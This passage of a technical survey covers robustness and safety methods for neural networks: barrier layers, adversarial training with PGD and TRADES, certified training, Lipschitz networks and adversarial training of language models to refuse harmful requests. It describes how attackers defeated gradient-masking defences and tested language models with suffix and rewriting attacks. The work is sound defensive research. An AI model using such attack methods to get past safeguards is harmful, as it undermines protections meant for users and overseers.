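The internal test data also influence the classifier's training, so the estimate would normally be too optimistic. Kim and colleagues compensate with conservative testing. They count an unsafe example as approved if any output within a small distance of the classifier's actual output would have led to approval, and a safe example as approved only if all nearby outputs would have. Suppose this doubles the approval rate for unsafe actions to 4% in the numerator and lowers the two rates in the denominator to 1% and 85%. The estimate then rises to about 0.52%. They proved that the result is a true upper bound if the distance is large enough and the internal test data resemble the inputs in use closely enough.

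The method was tested on production planning, a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. With 10 million internal test examples, the robot's collision rate fell below one in 10,000, which none of the other methods achieved. At similar performance, the largest safety improvements were 28-fold for planning, 140-fold for the robot and threefold for the language model.

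The robot results are impressive, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The classifier only approves or rejects, so every approved action gets the same estimated probability of harm. If it always approves answers about one kind of poison, those answers can be harmful every time while the average over all approved answers stays below the limit. The language model's harmlessness labels came from the Safe RLHF cost model, so they miss any harm that the cost model misses.

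This approach may also need a lot of data. Kim and colleagues proved that the required number of internal test examples grows no faster than $\alpha^{-n}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $n$ is the number of input measurements. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as much data with two measurements and about 1,000 times as much with ten. The formula is an upper limit, so the real need may be much smaller, but camera images contain so many measurements that the limit is too high to be reassuring.

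### Building the requirement into the network

When a requirement has a simple mathematical form, engineers can build a network that cannot violate it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend this over the Lagrangian method when possible.

Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, added a final layer that corrects a controller's output before the vehicle acts on it. In one of their simulations, cars merging onto a road must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. With $s$ for the distance between the cars, $v$ for the car's own speed and $v_f$ for the speed of the car in front, the safety margin is $B=s-1.8v$, which must never become negative. The layer enforces

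$$\dot B+p\,B\ge0,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad a\le\frac{v_f-v+p\,B}{1.8}$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of the margin, $a$ is the car's acceleration and $p$ is a positive number. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never gets below it.

For example, a car travels at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind a car travelling at 18, so its margin is 4 metres. With $p=1$, the layer permits acceleration of up to 1.1 metres per second squared. With $p=0.1$, it requires braking of at least 0.9 metres per second squared. The network outputs both a proposed acceleration and $p$, and the layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted acceleration closest to the proposal. Gradients pass through this calculation, so the network learns with the layer in place. Conventional safety filters fix $p$ in advance and often intervene too early.

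In a second simulation, Xiao and colleagues trained a robot to steer around an obstacle with a radius of 6 metres, then enlarged the obstacle. An ordinary network drove into it. BarrierNet and a conventional filter both avoided it, and BarrierNet stayed closer to the ideal path than the filter did. In the merging task, the layer took less than a hundredth of a second, while calculating the optimal control took 30 seconds. The guarantee holds in continuous time, but the controller acts in steps, so the gap sometimes dipped slightly below 1.8 seconds between steps when the network had learned from a controller that drove at the limit.

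The layer also needs an accurate model of how the vehicle moves and the locations of obstacles. If SMIRK's detector misses a pedestrian, the layer can't calculate or enforce a margin around them. The method can therefore make a controller safe only with respect to what the car perceives.

In *SMLE*, Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025) work with the same kind of rule as in property-driven training, but design the network so that the rule is quick to prove. They clip each signal entering the last layer to a lower and an upper bound, which come from functions much simpler than the rest of the network. The last layer receives values within these bounds whatever the complicated part computes, so a solver only has to check the rule for those values.

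Suppose the last layer receives two signals, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each clipped to between 0 and 1, and outputs $3z_1-2z_2+1$, which must never exceed 3. The solver finds the worst case, $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, where the output is 4. Training then makes the smallest change to the last layer that removes the violation, which gives $2.5z_1-2z_2+0.5$, with a maximum of exactly 3. The method makes one such correction after every gradient step and repeats the corrections at the end until the solver finds no more violations. The method is cautious, because real inputs may never produce $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$ together, and the correction may then reduce accuracy to prevent a case that cannot occur.

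Francobaldi and Lombardi tested SMLE on artificial regression problems, forecasts that must not jump too much from one step to the next, and labelling tasks in which certain labels must not appear together. The solver eventually found no violations in any of the networks. Accuracy was usually slightly lower than with the alternatives. One alternative, correcting the training labels and then training normally, produced networks that in the worst cases broke the rule on more than half of the test examples. Another, correcting each output while the network is in use, always obeyed the rule but could be about 8,000 times slower on the hardest labelling tasks. SMLE took about twice as long as an ordinary network. Its guarantee does not yet fully account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which a certified system would have to address.

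SMLE works only for rules whose input region someone can write down. Francobaldi and Lombardi therefore left out the requirement that a small change to an input must not change the answer, because it applies around every input the network will receive in use, and nobody has a list of those inputs.

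## Training on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training addresses the requirement that Francobaldi and Lombardi left out, that a small change to an input must not change the answer. At each training step, engineers search for the small change to each example that most increases the network's error, then train the network on the altered version. This does not guarantee that the network will meet the requirement. The argument for searching is that ordinary data contain almost none of the most damaging inputs, and random noise rarely produces them.

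### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model shows the problem with simple arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and here a positive score means "pedestrian". With weights (2, −1, 0.5) and inputs (0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the score is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3. Now let each input change by at most 0.1. The most damaging change lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, so the score falls by

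$$0.1\times(2+1+0.5)=0.35$$

The altered input is (0.1, 0.4, 0.3), its score is −0.05, and the model no longer reports the pedestrian.

In general the score can fall by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, which grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If every weight had a size of 0.1 and every input could change by 8/255 of the brightness range, the worst change would move the score by about 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.17. Testing a detector with random noise therefore reveals very little about its worst case.

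### The search and the training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a min-max problem. In the notation used so far,

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{x'\in\,\mathcal{U}(x_i)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the loss on the most harmful version of an example in the perturbation set $\mathcal{U}(x_i)$, and training minimises the average of these worst cases. For the linear model the maximum is exact. Training would use the score −0.05 instead of 0.3, which raises the cross-entropy from 0.554 to 0.718. For a deep network the exact maximum is normally out of reach, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

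1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the limit $\varepsilon$.
2. Hold the network's parameters fixed and calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the network on the result.

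Steps 2 to 4 in one formula are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{U}(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{t}),y\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 with a limit of 8, on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with an original value of 120 might start at 123, rise to 125 and 127, and then reach 129, which the projection cuts to 128. If the gradient changes sign at that point, the next step takes the pixel back to 126.

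Danskin's theorem supports the last step by showing that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the exact worst case is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD only approximates the worst case, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily in the experiments. Mądry and colleagues also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, which suggests that other gradient-based searches would not find much higher losses. However, all the searches could have missed a rare, much worse input.

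The main test was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against attacks that took a single large step, 50.0% against seven small steps and 45.8% against twenty. Training against PGD failed on very small networks, which gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training worked on the same networks.

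### TRADES

Plain adversarial training uses only altered images. TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates two ways of failing. A network can be wrong about the unaltered image, or it can be right about that image and change its answer nearby. The loss has a term for each:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in\,\mathcal{U}(x_i)}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

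The first term is cross-entropy on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original, and is zero if they are identical. The weight $\beta$ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

Suppose one network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.6 under the worst change. The divergence is 0.226, so with $\beta=5$ the total is 0.105 + 1.131 ≈ 1.24. Another network gives 0.8, falling to 0.7, for a total of 0.223 + 0.129 ≈ 0.35. The second network is less confident, but its TRADES loss is much lower because its output is steadier. The KL term does not use the correct answer $y$, so engineers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

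*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that a medium-sized network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, without extra data, reached 84.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 55.2% under a strong set of attacks. TRADES is still a penalty with a fixed weight, so Ramirez and colleagues' criticisms of such penalties apply to $\beta$ too.

### Robustness that was not there

A search for harmful inputs can fail because none exist or because the search is poor, and the score looks the same either way. In 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers on defences that were claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of the nine defences relied on gradients that gave an attacker no useful direction. They broke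 six of the seven completely, cutting accuracy under attack to between 0% and 9%, and broke the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that held up.

For example, a defence may round pixel values before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, PGD stays where it started, and the network seems robust even though the harmful inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues bypassed defences like this by ignoring the extra processing when they calculated the gradient, since the processing barely changes its input. When a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The fuzzy-logic losses that Flinkow and colleagues tested misled engineers in much the same way, because their flat regions stopped the search.

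Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a gradient search for harmful inputs is faulty: one large step does more damage than many small ones, an attacker who cannot see inside the network does better than one who can, random sampling finds harmful inputs that the search missed, or accuracy stays above zero even when the permitted change is very large. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy with changes of up to 0.7 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of more than 0.5 per pixel can turn every picture into the same grey square.

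*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends that researchers design an attack for each defence, with full knowledge of how it works, and describes tests without such adaptive attacks as being of very limited use. But adaptive attacks take skill and time, and results from different ones are hard to compare. There are more than 3,000 papers on the subject, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard created to test all models the same way. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: two improved forms of PGD, a search for the smallest change that flips the answer, and a random search that needs no gradients. None has settings to tune, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

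A network's measured accuracy can be much higher under a weaker attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network with 51.3% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack and 42.4% against the stronger AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) cites several models that did well against AutoAttack but had almost no accuracy under adaptive attacks, and warns that combining models at random can also defeat AutoAttack's gradient-free search. For this reason, RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Robust accuracy measured by attack is always an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack can lower the measurement.

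### Two kinds of overfitting

Late in adversarial training, accuracy on altered training images keeps rising, while accuracy on altered test images peaks and then falls. Researchers call this failure robust overfitting. It likely happens because the network must correctly classify every point in a region around each training image, which is much harder than classifying the image alone. A large network can do this by shaping its decision boundary around those particular images, but that shape helps little with new ones.

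*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports training and test accuracy for a leading CIFAR-10 network. On unaltered images, the network scored 99.4% on training data and 93.3% on test data, a gap of six percentage points. On attacked images, it scored 94.7% and 73.5%, a gap of 21 points, even though its developers had added 50 million synthetic images to the training data.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 that early stopping could match the gains of nearly all the newer methods over plain adversarial training. Engineers now commonly attack a set of validation images after each pass through the training data and keep the version of the network that does best. More data also helps. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so leading methods add synthetic ones, as *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine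 Tensor Network Representation* (2025) notes.

Catastrophic overfitting is more sudden. It affects training that saves computation by using a single large step instead of PGD. The network learns to handle the inputs that one step produces but remains vulnerable to others in the perturbation set. With changes of up to 12/255, one such network in the 2025 study of catastrophic overfitting scored 80.2% on unaltered images and 0.0% under AutoAttack, so ordinary accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a strong single-step method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, still below a multi-step method that needs several times as much computation.

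### The records and the gap to people

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 robust models on RobustBench in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. The leaderboard's best results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, date from that year. The network with the best CIFAR-10 result comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher ImageNet figure than the leaderboard's best.

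| Test and largest change per pixel | Model | Parameters | Training images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | about 365 million | 500 million samples, mostly synthetic | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | about 365 million | as above | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | about 200 million | about 1.3 million | 59.6% |
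| ImageNet, 4/255 | The same with MeanSparse | about 200 million | as above | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g (Wang and colleagues) | about 1 billion | more than 1 billion from the web | 71.0% |

The figures without MeanSparse are safer to rely on. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and replaces internal signals close to their average with that average, which removes small variations an attacker could exploit. It also removes the gradient for those signals, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it with gradient-free and adaptive attacks and found that most of the improvement remained, but many earlier defences that removed gradients were later broken.

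Wang and colleagues made training at their scale practical by starting with small images and one-step attacks, then finishing with full-size images and three-step attacks. They trained their network only against changes that were limited at each pixel. It still beat the previous best networks trained this way by about 14 and 13 points on two tests that each limited the total change in a different way.

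Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more computing could take the CIFAR-10 result. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, and fitted the loss on attacked images with formulas such as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and $E$ remains. Even with perfect synthetic data, $E$ corresponded to an accuracy of about 90%. Getting there with current methods would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. That estimate extends the fitted curves by some nine orders of magnitude, so its exact size means little, but it is strong evidence against closing the gap with scale alone.

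People also seem to reach about 90% accuracy. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would get the other 7,371 right, their average accuracy is 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something that looked like another class. Without these images, accuracy rises to 79.5% for the network and 96.5% for people, leaving the gap at about 17 points. The comparison favours people because the attacks targeted the network rather than human vision. Three researchers are also a small sample.

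Closing that gap would not by itself make a network categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found this in a study of 21 robust ImageNet models.

### Language models

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. A language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replacing one token with another is a jump, so PGD does not apply directly. Engineers can search over the text itself, but that is slow. Many therefore make the changes inside the model, where everything is numerical. In continuous adversarial training they alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. In latent adversarial training they alter the activations, the signals that pass between later layers. In simplified form the objective is

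$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(h(x)+\delta),\text{refusal}\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(h(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

where $h(x)$ stands for the embeddings or activations that a prompt $x$ produces. The first term teaches the model to refuse harmful requests even after the worst internal change of limited size. The second keeps it useful, because a model that refused everything would do very well on the first.

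The main argument for training on internal changes is that they can trigger harmful behaviour for which nobody has yet found a prompt. But some of these changes may correspond to no possible text, and training on those wastes effort and may make the model less useful. Researchers therefore test the finished models with real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), for example, uses six kinds of textual attack, four that add text to the end of a request and two that rewrite the whole prompt. It separately compares the quality of the models' ordinary answers with that of a reference model's answers.

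Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the compute this training needs or to target it better. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the examples on which attacks work best, so a mildly harmful request that easily gets past the model can count for more than a dangerous one. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) leaves most of the model unchanged and trains small corrections to its activations. These corrections worked best when they covered the last part of the prompt and excluded the final layers.

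*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computing it took to bring an attack's success rate below 10% on classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes. On a spam-detection task, the computing needed grew roughly as the 0.6th power of model size. At that rate, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much computing for its defence but ten times as much for its original training, so defence requires less computing relative to training as models grow. When the researchers trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, which matches the experience with single-step training on images. These results are encouraging about the computing that defence will require, but they are weak evidence about chatbots facing unfamiliar attacks, because the classifiers only chose between two labels and the final test used a longer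 run of the same kind of attack as the training.

Another approach uses more compute when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make models that handle images and text much more resistant to attacks, provided training has first taught them to apply their safety instructions to altered inputs. The extra compute therefore supplements robust training.

### Whether pixels are the hazard

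The dangers to a pedestrian on a country road are snow, glare, a dirty lens and an appearance missing from the training data, like that of SMIRK's construction worker, since nobody at the roadside can adjust every pixel in a passing car's camera. Training a model to resist one kind of change also protects it only partly against others. Athalye and colleagues point out that training against changes capped at each pixel gives only limited protection against other small distortions, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* notes that adversarial training can make a model worse on unusual inputs that no attacker designed.

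Whether adversarial training reduces total errors depends on how often attacks happen. In results from Mądry and colleagues, a network with ordinary training misclassified 4.8% of unaltered images, while one with adversarial training misclassified 12.7%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network was wrong 54.2% of the time. Even if the ordinary network got every attacked image wrong, it would make fewer errors overall as long as attackers altered less than about 15% of the images. On most roads, the share of altered images is realistically close to zero.

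Defenders of the method rightly reply that the min-max objective is not limited to pixels. The perturbation set can contain any changes that an engineer can describe and search. A small change to ACAS Xu's physical inputs, for example, represents sensor error, which every aircraft has. A safety engineer wants to know about the worst combination of errors within the sensors' stated accuracy. Users of a language model on the public internet choose the whole input, and some will look for the worst one. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for better definitions of which images count as similar.

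The reply is weaker for cameras. RobustBench lists benefits of small-perturbation training beyond security, including easier reuse of networks for new tasks and resistance to some unfamiliar changes. The results of Wang and colleagues support the last benefit, but their additional tests still used small numerical changes to pixels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested masks, overlaid objects and image corruptions, which are closer to what a camera meets. It found that larger models resisted them better, but the attack success rate fell only in proportion to the logarithm of model size. An engineer who wants a camera to withstand mud on the lens has to include mud in the perturbation set, and describing every way mud can land is much harder than limiting the change in each pixel to eight steps of brightness.

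## Training networks whose robustness can be proved

Adversarial training cannot prove that a network is robust, because its search for harmful inputs may miss one, even if the perturbation set could include every splash of mud. Supporters of certified training think that surviving known attacks is not enough for a safety case. They want a proof that no change within the perturbation set alters the network's answer, and they train networks so that a verifier can find that proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call such guarantees essential in safety-critical applications.

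Verifiers can rarely prove that networks trained on attacks are robust. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 to withstand changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. The first, trained on PGD attacks, classified 88.2% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.3% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The second, which used certified training, scored 81.6% and 70.7%, and the verifier proved robustness for 64.6% of the test images.

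That last figure is the certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, which is between 65% and 71% for the second network and between about 1% and 73% for the first. The first network may well be more robust than the second, but nobody can show that it is.

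### Bounding a network layer by layer

The simplest way to get a proof is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. Suppose that the inputs to a layer have centres $c$ and may each vary by a radius $r$ on either side. If the layer computes $Wx+b$, its outputs have

$$c'=Wc+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ without its minus signs. The activation function $\max(0,z)$ then turns an interval from $l$ to $u$ into one from $\max(0,l)$ to $\max(0,u)$, and the next layer starts from there.

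Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

1. The first unit computes $2x_1-x_2$. Its centre is 0.8 and its radius is 0.3, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the activation function leaves it unchanged.
2. The second unit computes $x_2-x_1+0.2$, which lies between −0.3 and 0.1. The activation function raises the lower end to 0.
3. The output is the first unit minus three times the second, so it is at least $0.5-0.3=0.2$.

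If a positive output means "pedestrian", this short calculation proves that the network reports the pedestrian for every permitted input.

Intervals can also be far too wide. Suppose $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two identical units pass $x$ to an output that subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2, because it allows one unit to be at 0.4 while the other is at 0.6. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, note that this kind of error grows exponentially with network depth.

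To turn the bound into a loss, let $\underline{z}_i$ be the proven lower bound on the margin by which the correct class outscores class $i$. Putting these worst-case margins into cross-entropy gives

$$\max_{x'\in\,\mathcal{U}(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\;\le\;\ell_{\text{ver}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-\underline{z}_i}\Big)$$

In the example, the margin is 0.8 at the centre of the inputs and at least 0.2 everywhere, so the loss rises from 0.371 at the centre to 0.598 at the lower bound. The bounds consist of sums, products and maxima, so gradient descent can reduce $\ell_{\text{ver}}$. To keep training stable, engineers start with a perturbation of zero and increase it slowly. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 runs at 2/255, this increase took 80 of the 160 passes through the data.

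### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Verifiers can use much tighter bounds than intervals. CROWN, for example, bounds each unit between two linear functions of the inputs, so it accounts for two units depending on the same $x$ and would give exactly 0 in the subtraction example. The most successful methods still train on intervals, the loosest bounds available, even though one would expect a tighter bound to make a better loss.

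Mao and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, attribute this to the shape of the loss. Tighter bounds can make the loss discontinuous and very sensitive to the network's parameters. In CROWN, the line that bounds a unit's output from below has a slope of either 0 or 1, whichever fits better, so a tiny change to one parameter can switch the slope and shift the bound abruptly. Interval bounds change more smoothly.

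Interval bounds also tighten during training, because the network adapts to them. In networks trained only with IBP, they end up close to the tightest possible bounds. Training achieves this by constraining the parameters so heavily that the network loses much of its ability to fit the data.

### Mixing attack and bound

The true worst-case loss lies between the loss at the most harmful input an attack finds, which is too low, and the interval loss, which is too high. Newer methods aim for something in between. SABR first runs a PGD attack, then draws a small box around the harmful input it found, inside the full perturbation set, and applies interval bounds only to that box. MTL-IBP, which *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced, takes a weighted average:

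$$\ell_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{ver}}$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the input found by the attack. Suppose that there are two classes, the attack lowers the margin to 0.6, and the intervals can only guarantee −0.5. The two losses are 0.437 and 0.974, and with $\alpha=0.5$ the average is 0.706.

For changes of 2/255, De Palma set $\alpha$ to just 0.004, which puts nearly all the weight on the adversarial loss. The interval loss still affects training because it is very large when the intervals are very wide. For example, a guaranteed margin of −100 gives an interval loss of about 100, which adds about 0.4 to the total loss. At 8/255, De Palma used $\alpha=0.5$.

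These mixed losses no longer bound the worst case, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. Robustness has to be proved after training, usually by branch and bound. If the bounds leave an image undecided, the verifier picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative and treats the two possibilities as separate cases. Within each case the unit is linear and the bounds are tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a harmful input. This can take time exponential in the number of units.

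Mao and colleagues compared eight training methods on the same seven-layer network, tuned each method's settings, and corrected faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training of this network reaches 91.3% accuracy.

| Training method | 2/255: unaltered | 2/255: attacked | 2/255: certified | 8/255: unaltered | 8/255: attacked | 8/255: certified |
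|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP (tighter) | 67.6% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

The "about 0%" figure comes from testing ten images per network, and the verifier could not prove robustness for any of them within 1,000 seconds. The tighter bounds of CROWN-IBP helped slightly at 2/255 and hurt at 8/255, so the paradox is only a tendency. Mixing clearly helps at 2/255. At 8/255 it adds almost nothing to certified accuracy, though it recovers some accuracy on unaltered images. Much of the progress earlier papers reported at large perturbations came from comparing a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one.

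Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, went further and tuned each method across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found large gains for the older methods too, and concluded that progress at 8/255 has stalled. They criticised the field's habit of tuning on the test images, but followed it in their main results to keep them comparable. When they tuned on separate validation data instead, the results were almost always worse.

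The table below lists the best certified accuracies for networks of this type, along with each network's accuracy on unaltered images. Mao and colleagues presented their results at a 2025 conference. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and the last row uses ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Test and largest change per pixel | Mao and colleagues: unaltered / certified | Best of 2026: unaltered / certified | Source of the 2026 result |
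|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (77/255) | 98.6% / 94.0% | 98.5% / 94.0% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.8% / 64.4% | 83.5% / 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.3% / 35.4% | 57.2% / 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0% / 27.7% | 39.8% / 30.7% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | – | 28.2% / 14.0% | De Palma |

Requiring a proof of robustness barely reduces accuracy on handwritten digits, but accuracy on photographs is poor. For perturbations of size 8/255, it is far below the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached under AutoAttack, partly because that network and its training set were much larger.

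De Palma tried to combine the two kinds of training by using an attack-trained network as a teacher. The certified network learned to imitate the teacher's internal signals while also minimising a mixed loss. At 2/255, this raised accuracy on unaltered images from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, it improved only accuracy on unaltered images.

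### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Another route is to limit how fast a network's output can change at all. A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input:

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Distance here is usually Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixels. If the correct class outscores the runner-up by a margin $m$, the answer cannot change unless the input moves by at least

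$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The $\sqrt2$ appears because one score can fall while the other rises. With $L=1$ and a margin of 1, no change to the input shorter than 0.707 can alter the answer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the theorem for other measures of distance.

Nearly every standard network has a Lipschitz constant, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, explains that multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid $L$ that is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give $L=1{,}024$, and the guaranteed radius for a margin of 1 is then only 0.0007. Researchers therefore build each layer with a constant of 1, for example from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, and training only has to widen the margins. Computing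 the certificate takes one run of the network, a subtraction and a division, with no branch and bound.

This makes the method practical for very large networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes such networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters, trained on ImageNet, which improved on the certified accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a radius of 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size alters each value by only about two thirds of one brightness step out of 255, although an attacker could also concentrate it on a few pixels.

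Lipschitz networks can also do well when the limit is on the change to each pixel. In De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10, SortNet, an earlier design, has a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 54.8% on unaltered images. None of the interval-trained networks comes close to this certified accuracy, and De Palma suspects that networks built on $\max(0,z)$ may have fundamental limits at perturbations this large. At 2/255 the interval-trained networks do better than SortNet, which has a certified accuracy of 56.9%. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the Lipschitz approach to networks that label every pixel, and one setting in its loss controls the balance between accuracy and robustness.

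### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019, treats the network as a closed box. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image, and returns the class that wins the most votes. If that class wins with a probability of at least $p_{\text{lower}}$, the vote cannot change for any alteration with a Euclidean length below

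$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{lower}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For $\sigma=0.25$ and a probability of 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32.

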